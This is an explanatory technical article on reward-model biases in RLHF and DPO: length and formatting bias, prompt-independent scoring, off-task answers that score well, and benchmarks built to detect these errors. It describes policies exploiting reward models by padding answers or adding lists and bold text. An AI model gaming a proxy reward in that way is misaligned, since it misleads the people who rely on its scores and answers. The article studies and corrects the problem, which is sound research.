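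- For Stack they used 100,000 pairs, taking the answer with more upvotes as the chosen one.
- RLCD supplied 40,000 pairs in which a language model wrote both answers, with instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the rejected one.

To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket:

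non-length gain = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (R_after,b − R_before,b)

n_b is the number of answers in bucket b, N is the total number of answers, and each R is an average reward. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the non-length gain is zero because neither bucket's average has changed.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
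|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a stronger penalty for leaving the starting model | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2% for WebGPT is based on few comparisons, because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. The run with the stronger penalty had more overlap and is probably more reliable, but even in that run about 85% of the gain came from longer answers. Stack answers started near the length limit, so PPO had less room to gain reward by lengthening them. The split also can't show how much of the length-related gain was undeserved, because that gain includes reward for longer answers with more correct facts.

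### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y) / L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer reaches a target length L, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The comparison also includes the longest of eight answers from the starting model. AlpacaFarm, a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, compared each result with the starting model's ordinary answers. The table gives win rates, with average token counts in brackets.

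| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no penalty for leaving the starting model | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Matching a token counter is a poor result for a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The simulated annotators may favour length themselves, but this can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers did clearly worse than the length-trained policy's answers despite being longer than their average. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the length target by being more descriptive.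 On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length formula also had nearly the same win rate as the one trained on the learned reward, with about half the tokens.

### Attempts to break the link

Four changes to PPO reduced the growth in answer length but didn't eliminate it. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty for moving away from the starting model, left overlong answers out of training, subtracted a length penalty from the reward, or rescaled the rewards. On WebGPT, the length penalty stopped reward from rising. The other three changes cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, and simulated annotators preferred the new answers to standard PPO's in 45% to 49% of comparisons. The length penalty also stopped reward from rising on Stack, and leaving out long answers did the same on Stack and RLCD. In every successful run across the three settings, answers were still longer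 than the starting model's.

Changes to the reward model were more informative. "Balanced" training drops pairs until the longer answer is chosen half the time at each size of length difference. "Low-confidence" training keeps roughly the half of the data on which an earlier reward model had the lowest confidence. "Random pairing" adds pairs in which the rejected answer comes from another prompt. Each cell gives accuracy on test pairs, then the average correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

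| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing worked best on Stack, where the resulting policy's outputs averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 at the start, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing produced a reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly changed the correlation. The low-confidence results also suggest that a few easy pairs don't cause the whole problem, since the WebGPT correlation stayed at 0.67 without them.

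A larger 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate, but the link between length and score is weaker in later reward models. Across the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, four of them recent, the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval's instructions averaged 0.10 in absolute size, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The prompts differ, but a drop that large suggests that careful data curation can weaken the link considerably. In *PIKA* (2025), however, a reward model still favored longer answers. It chose the longest of five answers for 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and its choices were on average 7.5% longer than the answers it rejected.

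### A format preference from under 1% of the data

Zhang and colleagues tested how small a skew in the training data can be and still bias a reward model. They used bold text and lists, which are easier to add and remove than length. They deleted every sample containing the format from UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They tested the trained reward model on 200 further pairs that differed only in the format. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted version about 50% of the time.

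Without added pairs, the model preferred lists 51.0% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, about 100 pairs at most, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. The preference for bold text took slightly more data to shift, rising from 57.5% to 61.0% at 0.14% and to 88.0% at 0.7%.

The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference for a feature even when that feature is uncommon in the data. So few pairs were probably enough because the two answers in each pair differed only in format, and the rest of the data contained no lists or bold text to counteract them. But every answer has a length, and ordinary data include many pairs in which the shorter answer won, so the experiment doesn't show that skewing 1% of pairs toward longer answers would create a length bias.

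Ordinary data can have a similar effect. RLHFlow is a collection of 700,000 pairs, and FsfairX is a reward model trained on it. The table compares the share of RLHFlow answers that contain each format with FsfairX's preferences. The last column again comes from pairs that differ only in format.

| Format | In chosen answers (%) | In rejected answers (%) | FsfairX prefers the version with it (%) |
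|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40 | 1.74 | 95.5 |
| List | 14.99 | 10.77 | 68.5 |
| Link | 2.15 | 1.89 | 64.5 |
| Affirmative phrase | 5.58 | 5.19 | 59.5 |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41 | 15.93 | 28.5 |
| Emoji | 0.49 | 0.61 | 15.0 |

FsfairX's preferences go in the same direction as its training data on all six formats, and are usually much stronger than the raw percentages would suggest. The preferences of Zephyr, which was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, go in the same direction as its data on only two of the six.

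Policies learn these preferences too. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model that favoured bold text and lists, the policy used more of both. The increase was larger with PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, which score new answers during training, than with a single round of DPO. One round of the repeated DPO, on 20,000 new pairs, had about as much effect as single-round DPO on 60,000.

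### Biased labels or shortcuts in training

Reward models may learn length bias from a preference already in the labels, or they may learn a shortcut that the labels barely support. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that the labels are skewed toward longer answers and that RLHF amplifies the skew.

The best evidence for biased labels comes from a reward model that tended to prefer shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues trained it on judgements of harmlessness, for which a short refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO didn't lengthen the policy's answers. The success of balancing on Stack and the agreement between FsfairX and its data also suggest that the labels are biased.

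*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that RLHF doubled the length of Reddit summaries, although the chosen summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. This is weaker evidence that the reward model uses length as a shortcut than it seems, because a small bias toward length in the labels can lead to a large increase even if the reward model estimates that bias accurately. The policy can keep gaining reward by adding words until the penalty for moving away from the starting model outweighs the bonus for length.

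A result on lists in the same work is harder to explain by bias in the labels. In a dialogue dataset, about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers were in list form, yet after RLHF the share rose to roughly 50% with three of five reward models and with the five combined. Equal overall rates could hide a preference for lists on certain prompts, but the data had no general skew toward lists for training to amplify. RLCD's correlation of 0.62 after balancing also suggests a shortcut, though balancing matches only token counts, and the chosen answers may have been more detailed in ways that tend to accompany length.

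Both explanations seem partly right. The labels usually determine whether the reward model favors longer or shorter answers, while the strength of the bias depends on how much the model can learn besides length. That would explain why balancing helped on Stack, where the model still reached 61.9% accuracy without relying on length, and failed on WebGPT, where it could learn almost nothing else.

### Why DPO lengthens answers too

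DPO makes answers longer even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *A Long Way to Go* reports that DPO raised average answer length in all three of its settings, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Park and colleagues found that DPO answers were about twice as long as the chosen answers in the dialogue and summary data, where chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On the dialogue data, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, but answers kept getting longer.

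One cause is the same skew in the labels. Another may be the loss itself, which uses the policy's own probabilities as scores. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the score gap between a chosen answer of T_w tokens and a rejected one of T_l tokens is a difference of two sums:

Δ = β Σ_{t=1..T_w} log(π / π_ref) − β Σ_{t=1..T_l} log(π / π_ref)

Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the log-ratio is 0.01 for every token. The sums are 3 and 1, so the chosen answer scores higher only because it is longer. If the lengths were reversed, the rejected answer would score higher. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is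 shorter.

The conclusion that pairs with long chosen answers dominate training doesn't quite follow, because DPO gives a pair less weight as Δ grows. A related argument in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) has a more serious gap. The paper shows that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely answer, which is usually the longer one. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and a tiny probability also moves less when those parameters change. The two effects cancel, so the loss pushes equally hard on the log-probabilities of both answers.

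The experiments by Lu and colleagues are more convincing than the theory. They drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before this training, 51.0 after training on the first subset, and 40.6 after training on the second. When Lu and colleagues changed the loss to sample the same number of tokens from both answers, the score after training on the second subset rose to 49.7. Since the pairs were the same, the drop must have come largely from the way DPO sums over tokens.

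That fault explains only part of the growth in length. On the full dataset, DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers from 262 to 372 tokens, and the corrected loss still lengthened them to 339. The growth also depends on the starting model. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through RLHF and DPO, went from 421 to 422 tokens under ordinary DPO.

Park and colleagues attribute the preference for length to a failure to generalise. The score implied by DPO had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that score on the policy's own answers. Some of this comes from the measure itself, because a policy on average gives its own answers a higher probability than the starting model does, and the difference adds up with every token. A correlation with length could therefore appear even if the policy had no preference for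 long answers.

The correlation still matters in practice because some developers use the implied score to label new pairs for another round of training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) found that the chosen answers in such pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, whereas the length differences in its UltraFeedback data were almost symmetric. Without a correction, the next round of DPO would train on labels much more skewed toward longer answers than the original ones.

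## Why off-task answers can receive high scores

In the opening example, a faulty reward model ranked an answer about browning above a correct answer about why dough rises. Reward models can make this mistake because their training rarely requires them to check that an answer fits its prompt. Both answers in a training pair usually respond to the same prompt, so a model can often identify the better one by comparing the answers alone.

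### A scorer that ignores the prompt

Here are two invented training pairs, with scores from a scorer that never looks at the prompt.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Score | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does dough rise? | Yeast gives off gas, and gluten traps it. | 2 | Flour is light, so it floats upwards. | 0 |
| Why does crust turn brown? | Heat makes sugars and proteins react. | 3 | Ovens are dark inside. | 1 |

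The scorer ranks both pairs correctly. The score gap in each pair is 2, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each chosen answer an 88% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13 per pair. A scorer that used the prompts and produced the same gaps would have the same loss.

The two scorers differ only when someone swaps the answers. If the prompt asks why dough rises, the blind scorer ranks the browning answer (3) above the yeast answer (2). If the prompt asks about the crust, the same ranking happens to be right. Changing the scores wouldn't solve the problem, because the correct order depends on the prompt and a blind scorer's order doesn't. *RMGAP* (2026) bases a test on a similar idea, using four fixed answers and prompts that each suit a different answer. A blind scorer would choose the same answer every time and be right for one prompt in four.

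Real preference data may be fairly close to this example. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a prompt's internal representation from an answer. A large reconstruction error suggests that the answer doesn't fit the prompt. On 300 labelled pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety, the chosen answer had the smaller error only about half the time. We would expect this if both answers were usually on topic, although the measure may be too crude to detect that one answer addresses the question more directly.

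A reward model that takes the topic into account can still give a high score to the wrong kind of text. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues trace this to training that compares only answers to the same prompt, which leaves an arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores. They argue that the model associates part of this offset with the answers' usual format. Suppose every request for an academic paper comes with two papers and every request for a brief comes with two briefs. If papers acquire a higher offset than briefs, no training pair corrects it, because none compares a paper with a brief. If a policy later answers a request for a brief with a paper on the right topic, the paper may score higher than a brief would.

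Wang and colleagues give an example in which a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article on that theme higher than an actual advertisement, at −3.01 against −3.15. They then trained a model to predict each prompt's average score, penalised scores for straying from that average, and subtracted the prediction. With these changes, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. The subtraction removes the same amount from every answer to a prompt, so it can't have changed the order, and the improvement must have come from the changed training.

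### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

To measure how much a reward model relies on the answer alone, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

The prompt-free reward, r_free, depends only on the answer, while the prompt-related reward, r_related, depends on both the prompt x and the answer. Since preferences depend only on score differences, Mao and colleagues split the score gap between two answers, Δ(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), into a prompt-free gap and a prompt-related gap. The prompt-free gap is the preference the model would have without knowing the prompt, and the prompt-related gap is what the prompt adds.

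Averaging each answer's score over many prompts would be a simpler method, but a few extreme scores can dominate the average. In one of their examples, the first answer scores 1,000,000 under 0.1% of prompts and 0 under the rest, where the second answer scores 1. The first answer has by far the higher average and loses 99.9% of the time. Mao and colleagues therefore average preferences instead of scores. The prompt-free gap Δ_free is the number that satisfies

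E_x[logistic(Δ(x) − Δ_free)] = 1/2

and the prompt-related gap is Δ(x) − Δ_free. After this subtraction, the model on average favours neither answer until it has the prompt.

For example, suppose two prompts are equally likely and the gaps under them are 3 and −1. Then the prompt-free gap Δ_free is 1, because subtracting 1 leaves prompt-related gaps of 2 and −2, and logistic(2) and logistic(−2) average one half. The blind scorer in the table has a gap of 2 under every prompt, so its prompt-free gap is 2 and its prompt-related gap is zero.

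The equation comes from conditions on mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable carries about another. The prompt-free preference, which the model has without the prompt, must carry no information about the prompt or the prompt-related preference. A useless split, with one gap infinite and the other minus infinity, would also meet these conditions. Mao and colleagues rule it out by maximising the entropy of the prompt-related preference, and prove that the equation gives the optimal split. The left-hand side of the equation falls steadily as Δ_free rises, so a binary search can find Δ_free without training another model.

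In principle, the average should give more weight to prompts that were likely to produce both answers. Most datasets don't record those probabilities, so Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed weight p and split the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. The result depends on these weights. With p = 1, the method counts the whole gap as prompt-free, even for a model that uses every prompt perfectly.

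They also ran a more direct test on QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, using two of the datasets it was trained on. When they replaced the prompt for each pair of answers with random ones, the score gaps stayed centred near their original values, so the prompt had contributed little to them. Some of the remaining preference may be legitimate, because a false or incoherent answer is worse than a true and clear one under almost any prompt. Prompt-free reward does harm when it favours something irrelevant or outweighs how well the answer fits the prompt.

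#### Choosing which pairs to train on

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs the reward model trains on at each step. Their algorithm computes Δ_free for a sample of pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, and splits the values into a low and a high cluster. It trains on pairs below a moving average of the boundary between the clusters. It returns the other pairs to the dataset for possible later use, but only a limited number of times. When Δ_free is high, the model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one without seeing the prompt, so more training on that pair could reinforce a shortcut. A negative value means that the model scores the rejected answer higher without the prompt, which training can correct.

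They tested this on two altered versions of SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit. In the first, the chosen answer was longer in 80% of pairs. In the second, they copied half of the pairs, reversed the copies' labels, and added a sentence to each copied prompt asking for the shortest or longest possible answer, so that the reversed label was right. They also trained on 300,000 ordinary pairs from RLHFlow. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), where guessing would score 50%.

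| Training data and base model | Ordinary training (%) | Prioritised pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SHP with a length skew, Llama 1B | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| SHP with reversed copies, Llama 1B | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| RLHFlow, Llama 8B | 72 | 82 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral 7B | 66 | 75 |

Training on SHP without the reversed copies gave 52.0%. Adding the copies lowered the score by 5.6 points with ordinary training but only 0.4 with prioritised training. The length rule made the copies easy to learn, and the prioritised algorithm mostly trained on the original pairs instead. Prioritised training may have avoided the larger drop by skipping the copies, so the result doesn't necessarily show that the model learned to use the prompt or how the added sentence should change its choice.

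The RLHFlow results are more useful in practice because no bias was deliberately added to that data. In tests with reward models trained on unaltered SHP data, the policies' length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate also rose, from 30.5% to 40.6% for DPO and from 35.8% to 44.7% for best-of-32 sampling. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that real scores may not be a sum of separate parts, so they use the split to select training pairs and don't use the prompt-related part as a reward.

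### Training on answers to other prompts

A more obvious remedy is to show the reward model some off-task answers during training. *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with answers already in the dataset.

They start from a causal graph with six variables. The prompt X and the answers Y₁ and Y₂ determine a contextual signal S, meaning how much better one answer serves the prompt. The answers alone determine an artefact A, such as a difference in length or format. S should determine the preference label C, but A may affect it too. Ordinary training data may not show whether A affects C, as in Shen and colleagues' account of length as a confounder.

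To separate S from A, Liu and colleagues combine each training example with two others drawn at random. This gives six answers and therefore 15 possible pairs under the original prompt, 14 of them new. They label the new pairs by rule:

- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, it wins, even if it was the rejected answer in its original pair.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

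The blind scorer can't fit these labels because they rank the same answers differently under different prompts. The yeast answer must now score higher than the browning answer under the first prompt and lower under the second. The two crust answers must tie under the dough prompt, although one scores higher than the other under its own prompt.

The new pairs also weaken the link between length and winning. In the full set of pairs where only one answer belongs to the prompt, every answer wins four times and loses four times, so a long answer has no advantage. However, Liu and colleagues scored only a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original 700,000 pairs made 2.4 million examples, so the ordinary model must have been off by that much on about a third of the new pairs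 it scored. That count includes ties, where the model's only error was to score one answer higher than the other.

The table compares the ordinary and robust models on RewardBench. Both start from Gemma-2-9b-it and evaluate two answers together instead of scoring each one separately.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary (%) | RRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Chat Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
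| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

The average answer after DPO also fell from 2,416 characters with the ordinary model's labels to 1,723 with RRM's. The length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the raw win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. Leaving out the tied pairs hardly changed these results. Liu and colleagues also tested adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers before training. Best-of-n sampling then picked answers containing the phrase less often with RRM than with the ordinary model.

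*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparisons with random answers from other prompts are effective. In their RLHFlow experiments, Mao and colleagues found that RRM beat ordinary training by five points with Llama and four with Mistral, but scored five points below their own method with both. They suggest that RRM's artificial pairs interfere with what the model learns from real preferences.

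Liu and colleagues claim to prove that the added pairs remove the causal link from artefact to label. The proof is too optimistic, because a model could match all the new labels and still be biased towards length. It could choose the answer that fits the prompt when only one does, call a tie when neither does, and pick the longer answer when both do. About 60% of the original pairs, which remain in the training data, would reinforce that preference for the longer answer. The labels don't rule out this behaviour, though the shorter policy outputs suggest that RRM didn't fully learn it.

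Random answers are also easy to recognise as off-task. An answer about tax law shares almost no vocabulary with a question about dough, so a model can reject it by matching topics. To reject an explanation of why bread browns, the model must identify which fact about bread would answer the question. A random draw from 700,000 examples will seldom produce an answer that is on topic but doesn't answer the question, and none of the tests above examines such answers separately.

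Lu and colleagues add a measure of fit to the training loss instead of adding new pairs. They trained their decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, reasoning that answers to the same prompt share its intent but differ in style. The loss trains the reward model to score the chosen answer further above the rejected one when the chosen answer has the smaller reconstruction error. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. But a good refusal of a harmful request can look more off-topic than a dangerous answer that complies, so they switch the adjustment off when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set amount.

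### Scoring without the question

If a reward model depends on the prompt, removing the prompt should make its choices much worse. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this on reward models for mathematics. These models estimate whether a solution is correct and learn from labels on individual solutions, not from comparisons, so the two-prompt argument doesn't apply to them directly.

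In best-of-8 sampling, the researchers gave the reward model the real question, no question, or a question from another problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four test sets. The Skywork reward model chose among solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the other two reward models chose among solutions from a 1-billion-parameter general model.

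| Reward model | No selection | Real question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the two Llama models kept about three-quarters of the gain from selection. With the wrong question, they did slightly worse than no selection. Their scores clearly depend on the question when one is given, since a scorer that ignored the question would have made the same choices in all three conditions.

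Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a text is consistent than on whether it solves the problem. The results partly support this, but a worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers and shows what is being calculated, so the model may infer the missing question. All eight candidates also attempt the same problem, so choosing among them mostly means finding mistakes in the working. This provides little evidence about whether the model would reject a correct solution to a different problem.

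The researchers also measured how much individual scores changed. Removing the question generally changed them least, swapping in an unrelated question had a moderate effect, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Perhaps the model relies on the solution alone when the question is unrelated, but detects a contradiction when only the numbers differ. These measurements don't distinguish increases from decreases, so they can't show how often an off-task solution would pass.

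Some of a reward model's sensitivity to the prompt can itself be bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score identical answers after changing only the demographic attribute in the prompt. The same answer scored higher when the prompt contained "white" or "male" than when it contained their counterparts.

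### A reward built from length and relevance

With a learned reward model, it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from relevance. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, approached the problem from the other direction. They built a reward from features that anyone can read and checked whether training on it also raised the scores of a strong learned model, StarlingRM-34B. They call this reverse reward engineering. For open-ended questions, their reward is

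R = (words / 100) × (distinct trigrams / all trigrams) × relevance

A trigram is a run of three words, so the second factor falls when the answer repeats itself. Relevance is the similarity between the question and the answer, measured by Contriever, a model built for document search. Because the formula multiplies the factors, extra words add little to the score when relevance is low. For closed questions, such as how many films a series has, the formula drops length and replaces relevance to the question with similarity to a reference answer. GPT-4 classified which questions were closed.

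Kim and Seo trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. Every 500 steps, they scored its answers with the formula and with Starling. In the table, agreement is the Spearman correlation between these two scores over training. GPT-4 judged which sentences were relevant.

| Reward used in training | Agreement with Starling | Average tokens | Relevant sentences (%) |
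|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 126 | 85.9 |
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 76.5 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 285 | 81.6 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 84.8 |
| Full formula with two question types | 0.99 | 243 | 85.1 |
| SteamSHP-XL, a learned reward model | – | 154 | 80.2 |
| StarlingRM-34B itself | – | 220 | 85.3 |

Rewarding length alone made answers less relevant and nearly three times as long. On a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, the share of relevant answers fell from 88.2% to 64.5%. A policy can easily exhaust the useful content for a question, and if each further word still increases the reward, it will add repetitive or off-topic text.

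The negative correlation seems to conflict with Singhal and colleagues' finding that a length formula worked about as well as a learned reward. Kim and Seo point out that the earlier runs lasted at most 400 steps, while in their own runs Starling's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. Kim and Seo's length reward also has no target length, so extra words always increase the reward.

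Training on relevance alone failed to raise Starling's score. The full formula can help train a policy, but it doesn't reliably identify the better of two answers. Its accuracy on RewardBench is 59.5%, against Starling's 85.1%. Its relevance term probably couldn't detect an off-task answer on a related topic either, since a search model would rate an explanation of browning as quite similar to a question about dough.

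### Where length and off-task errors part

Overlong and off-task answers can both score too well when the scorer doesn't see the prompt. It can't detect that an answer explains the wrong thing or exceeds a 30-word limit set by the prompt. If the scorer also gives credit for length, it will give the same credit to a padded answer, a digression and a long answer to another question.

But either error can occur without the other, as in the short, off-task browning answer and the long, on-task padded answer. A length penalty would lower the padded answer's score more and could leave the browning answer ahead. In a real example, SteamSHP-XL's policy wrote much shorter answers than Starling's policy, but a smaller share of its sentences were relevant.

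Conversely, a reward model can identify off-topic answers perfectly and still overrate padding that stays on topic. If extra words raise the score more under some prompts than others, part of the length bias is prompt-related, and lowering the prompt-free reward wouldn't remove that part.

Developers therefore need to test the two errors separately. An average over many kinds of error can hide a serious weakness. For example, *HARVE* (2026) found that eight reward models failed badly on particular subcategories of its RewardHackBench test. A gatekeeper that checked only the bread prompt's word limit would reject the padded answer but pass the one about browning.

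## Test sets for length and relevance errors

To test a reward model for length or relevance errors, a tester needs pairs of answers that differ in only one way. In the bread example, comparing the good answer A with the padded answer B tests for a length error, and comparing A with the off-task answer C tests for a relevance error. Comparing B with C would reveal little, because the two answers differ in both length and topic.

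Researchers usually measure accuracy on a test set, which is the share of comparisons in which the good answer scores highest. When each comparison has two answers, guessing gives 50% on average. Small sets call for caution, because a model that guesses on 100 pairs can easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. An accuracy far below 50% is more informative than one near it, because the model must be rewarding something the bad answers have in common.

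### Good answers to the wrong question

The most widely used off-task pairs come from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. One answer in each pair follows the instruction and the other departs from it. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels, compared with 66% and 63% in two earlier preference datasets. A hundred pairs, called Natural, come from existing preference data. The other 319 are adversarial: the bad answer is meant to look attractive.

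| Adversarial group | Pairs | Source of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to an instruction that GPT-4 had altered |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at an attractive but unhelpful or incorrect answer |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers' own constructions |

For the Neighbor group, Zeng and colleagues paired each instruction with the most similar one below a set similarity limit, so that the two would be related but ask for different things. The good answer was a weak model's reply to the original instruction, generated with LLaMA-7B. The bad answer was the dataset's own answer to the neighbouring instruction, written by a stronger model or a person. For the bread question, the good answer might be a clumsy account of yeast and the bad one a polished account of browning. A reward model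 that scores the quality of the writing without checking it against the prompt will choose the bad answer.

Zeng and colleagues then showed each candidate pair to four ChatGPT-based judges, in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked and edited the rest by hand. This filter makes the test hard, so a 40% error rate on these pairs doesn't imply that 40% of ordinary off-task answers would pass. The procedure also doesn't match the lengths of the two answers. A model might fail because it prefers longer or more polished text, even if it has some ability to judge relevance.

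In 2023, GPT-4 chose correctly on 64.2% of Neighbor pairs when given a bare prompt. Adding general rules, such as prioritizing whether the answer carries out the instruction, raised this to 78.7%. Accuracy reached 85.4% when GPT-4 also wrote its own reference answer and criteria specific to the instruction before judging.

The Chat Hard section of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) combines all 419 pairs with 37 MT-Bench pairs whose answers had similar ratings. Its score is the percentage of the 456 pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, so success on Natural pairs can offset failures on off-task pairs. Starling-RM-34B, the model that Kim and Seo used as their standard of quality, scored 57.2%. It got 91.0% of Natural pairs right, but only 31.3% of Neighbor pairs and 39.1% of GPTInst pairs. The best open model in that 2024 comparison, ArmoRM, scored 76.8% overall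 and 67.9% on Neighbor pairs.

### Nine comparisons for each prompt

LLMBar is of little use for measuring the effect of length because style, length and relevance can all vary within a pair. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, which varies style and factual correctness independently. For its chat part, GPT-4o answered factual questions from AlpacaEval and then inserted errors into its own answers. Human annotators confirmed that the original was correct and the altered copy wrong. The mathematics and code parts pair a correct GPT-4o attempt with an incorrect one, and a fourth part covers safety.

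GPT-4o's ordinary answers are detailed and use Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues had it produce a plain-text version without the formatting, and then a concise summary. Each prompt therefore has three correct answers and three wrong ones. The test compares every correct answer with every wrong one and sorts the nine comparisons into three groups:

- In the three easy comparisons, the correct answer is the more detailed or more heavily formatted one.
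- In the three normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.
- In the three hard comparisons, the wrong answer is the more detailed or more heavily formatted one.

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in each group. The dataset's statistics list 1,327 prompts, 129 of them in the chat part, but the text gives 183 for chat.

One chat prompt asks, "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" The correct answers say the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong ones say it illustrates quantum entanglement. The table shows how the word counter from the earlier example, which gives one point per 100 words, would do on this item. Numbers in brackets are word counts.

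| | Wrong, concise (19) | Wrong, detailed (42) | Wrong, formatted (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise (19)** | Tie (normal) | Loss (hard) | Loss (hard) |
| **Correct, detailed (51)** | Win (easy) | Win (normal) | Loss (hard) |
| **Correct, formatted (112)** | Win (easy) | Win (easy) | Win (normal) |

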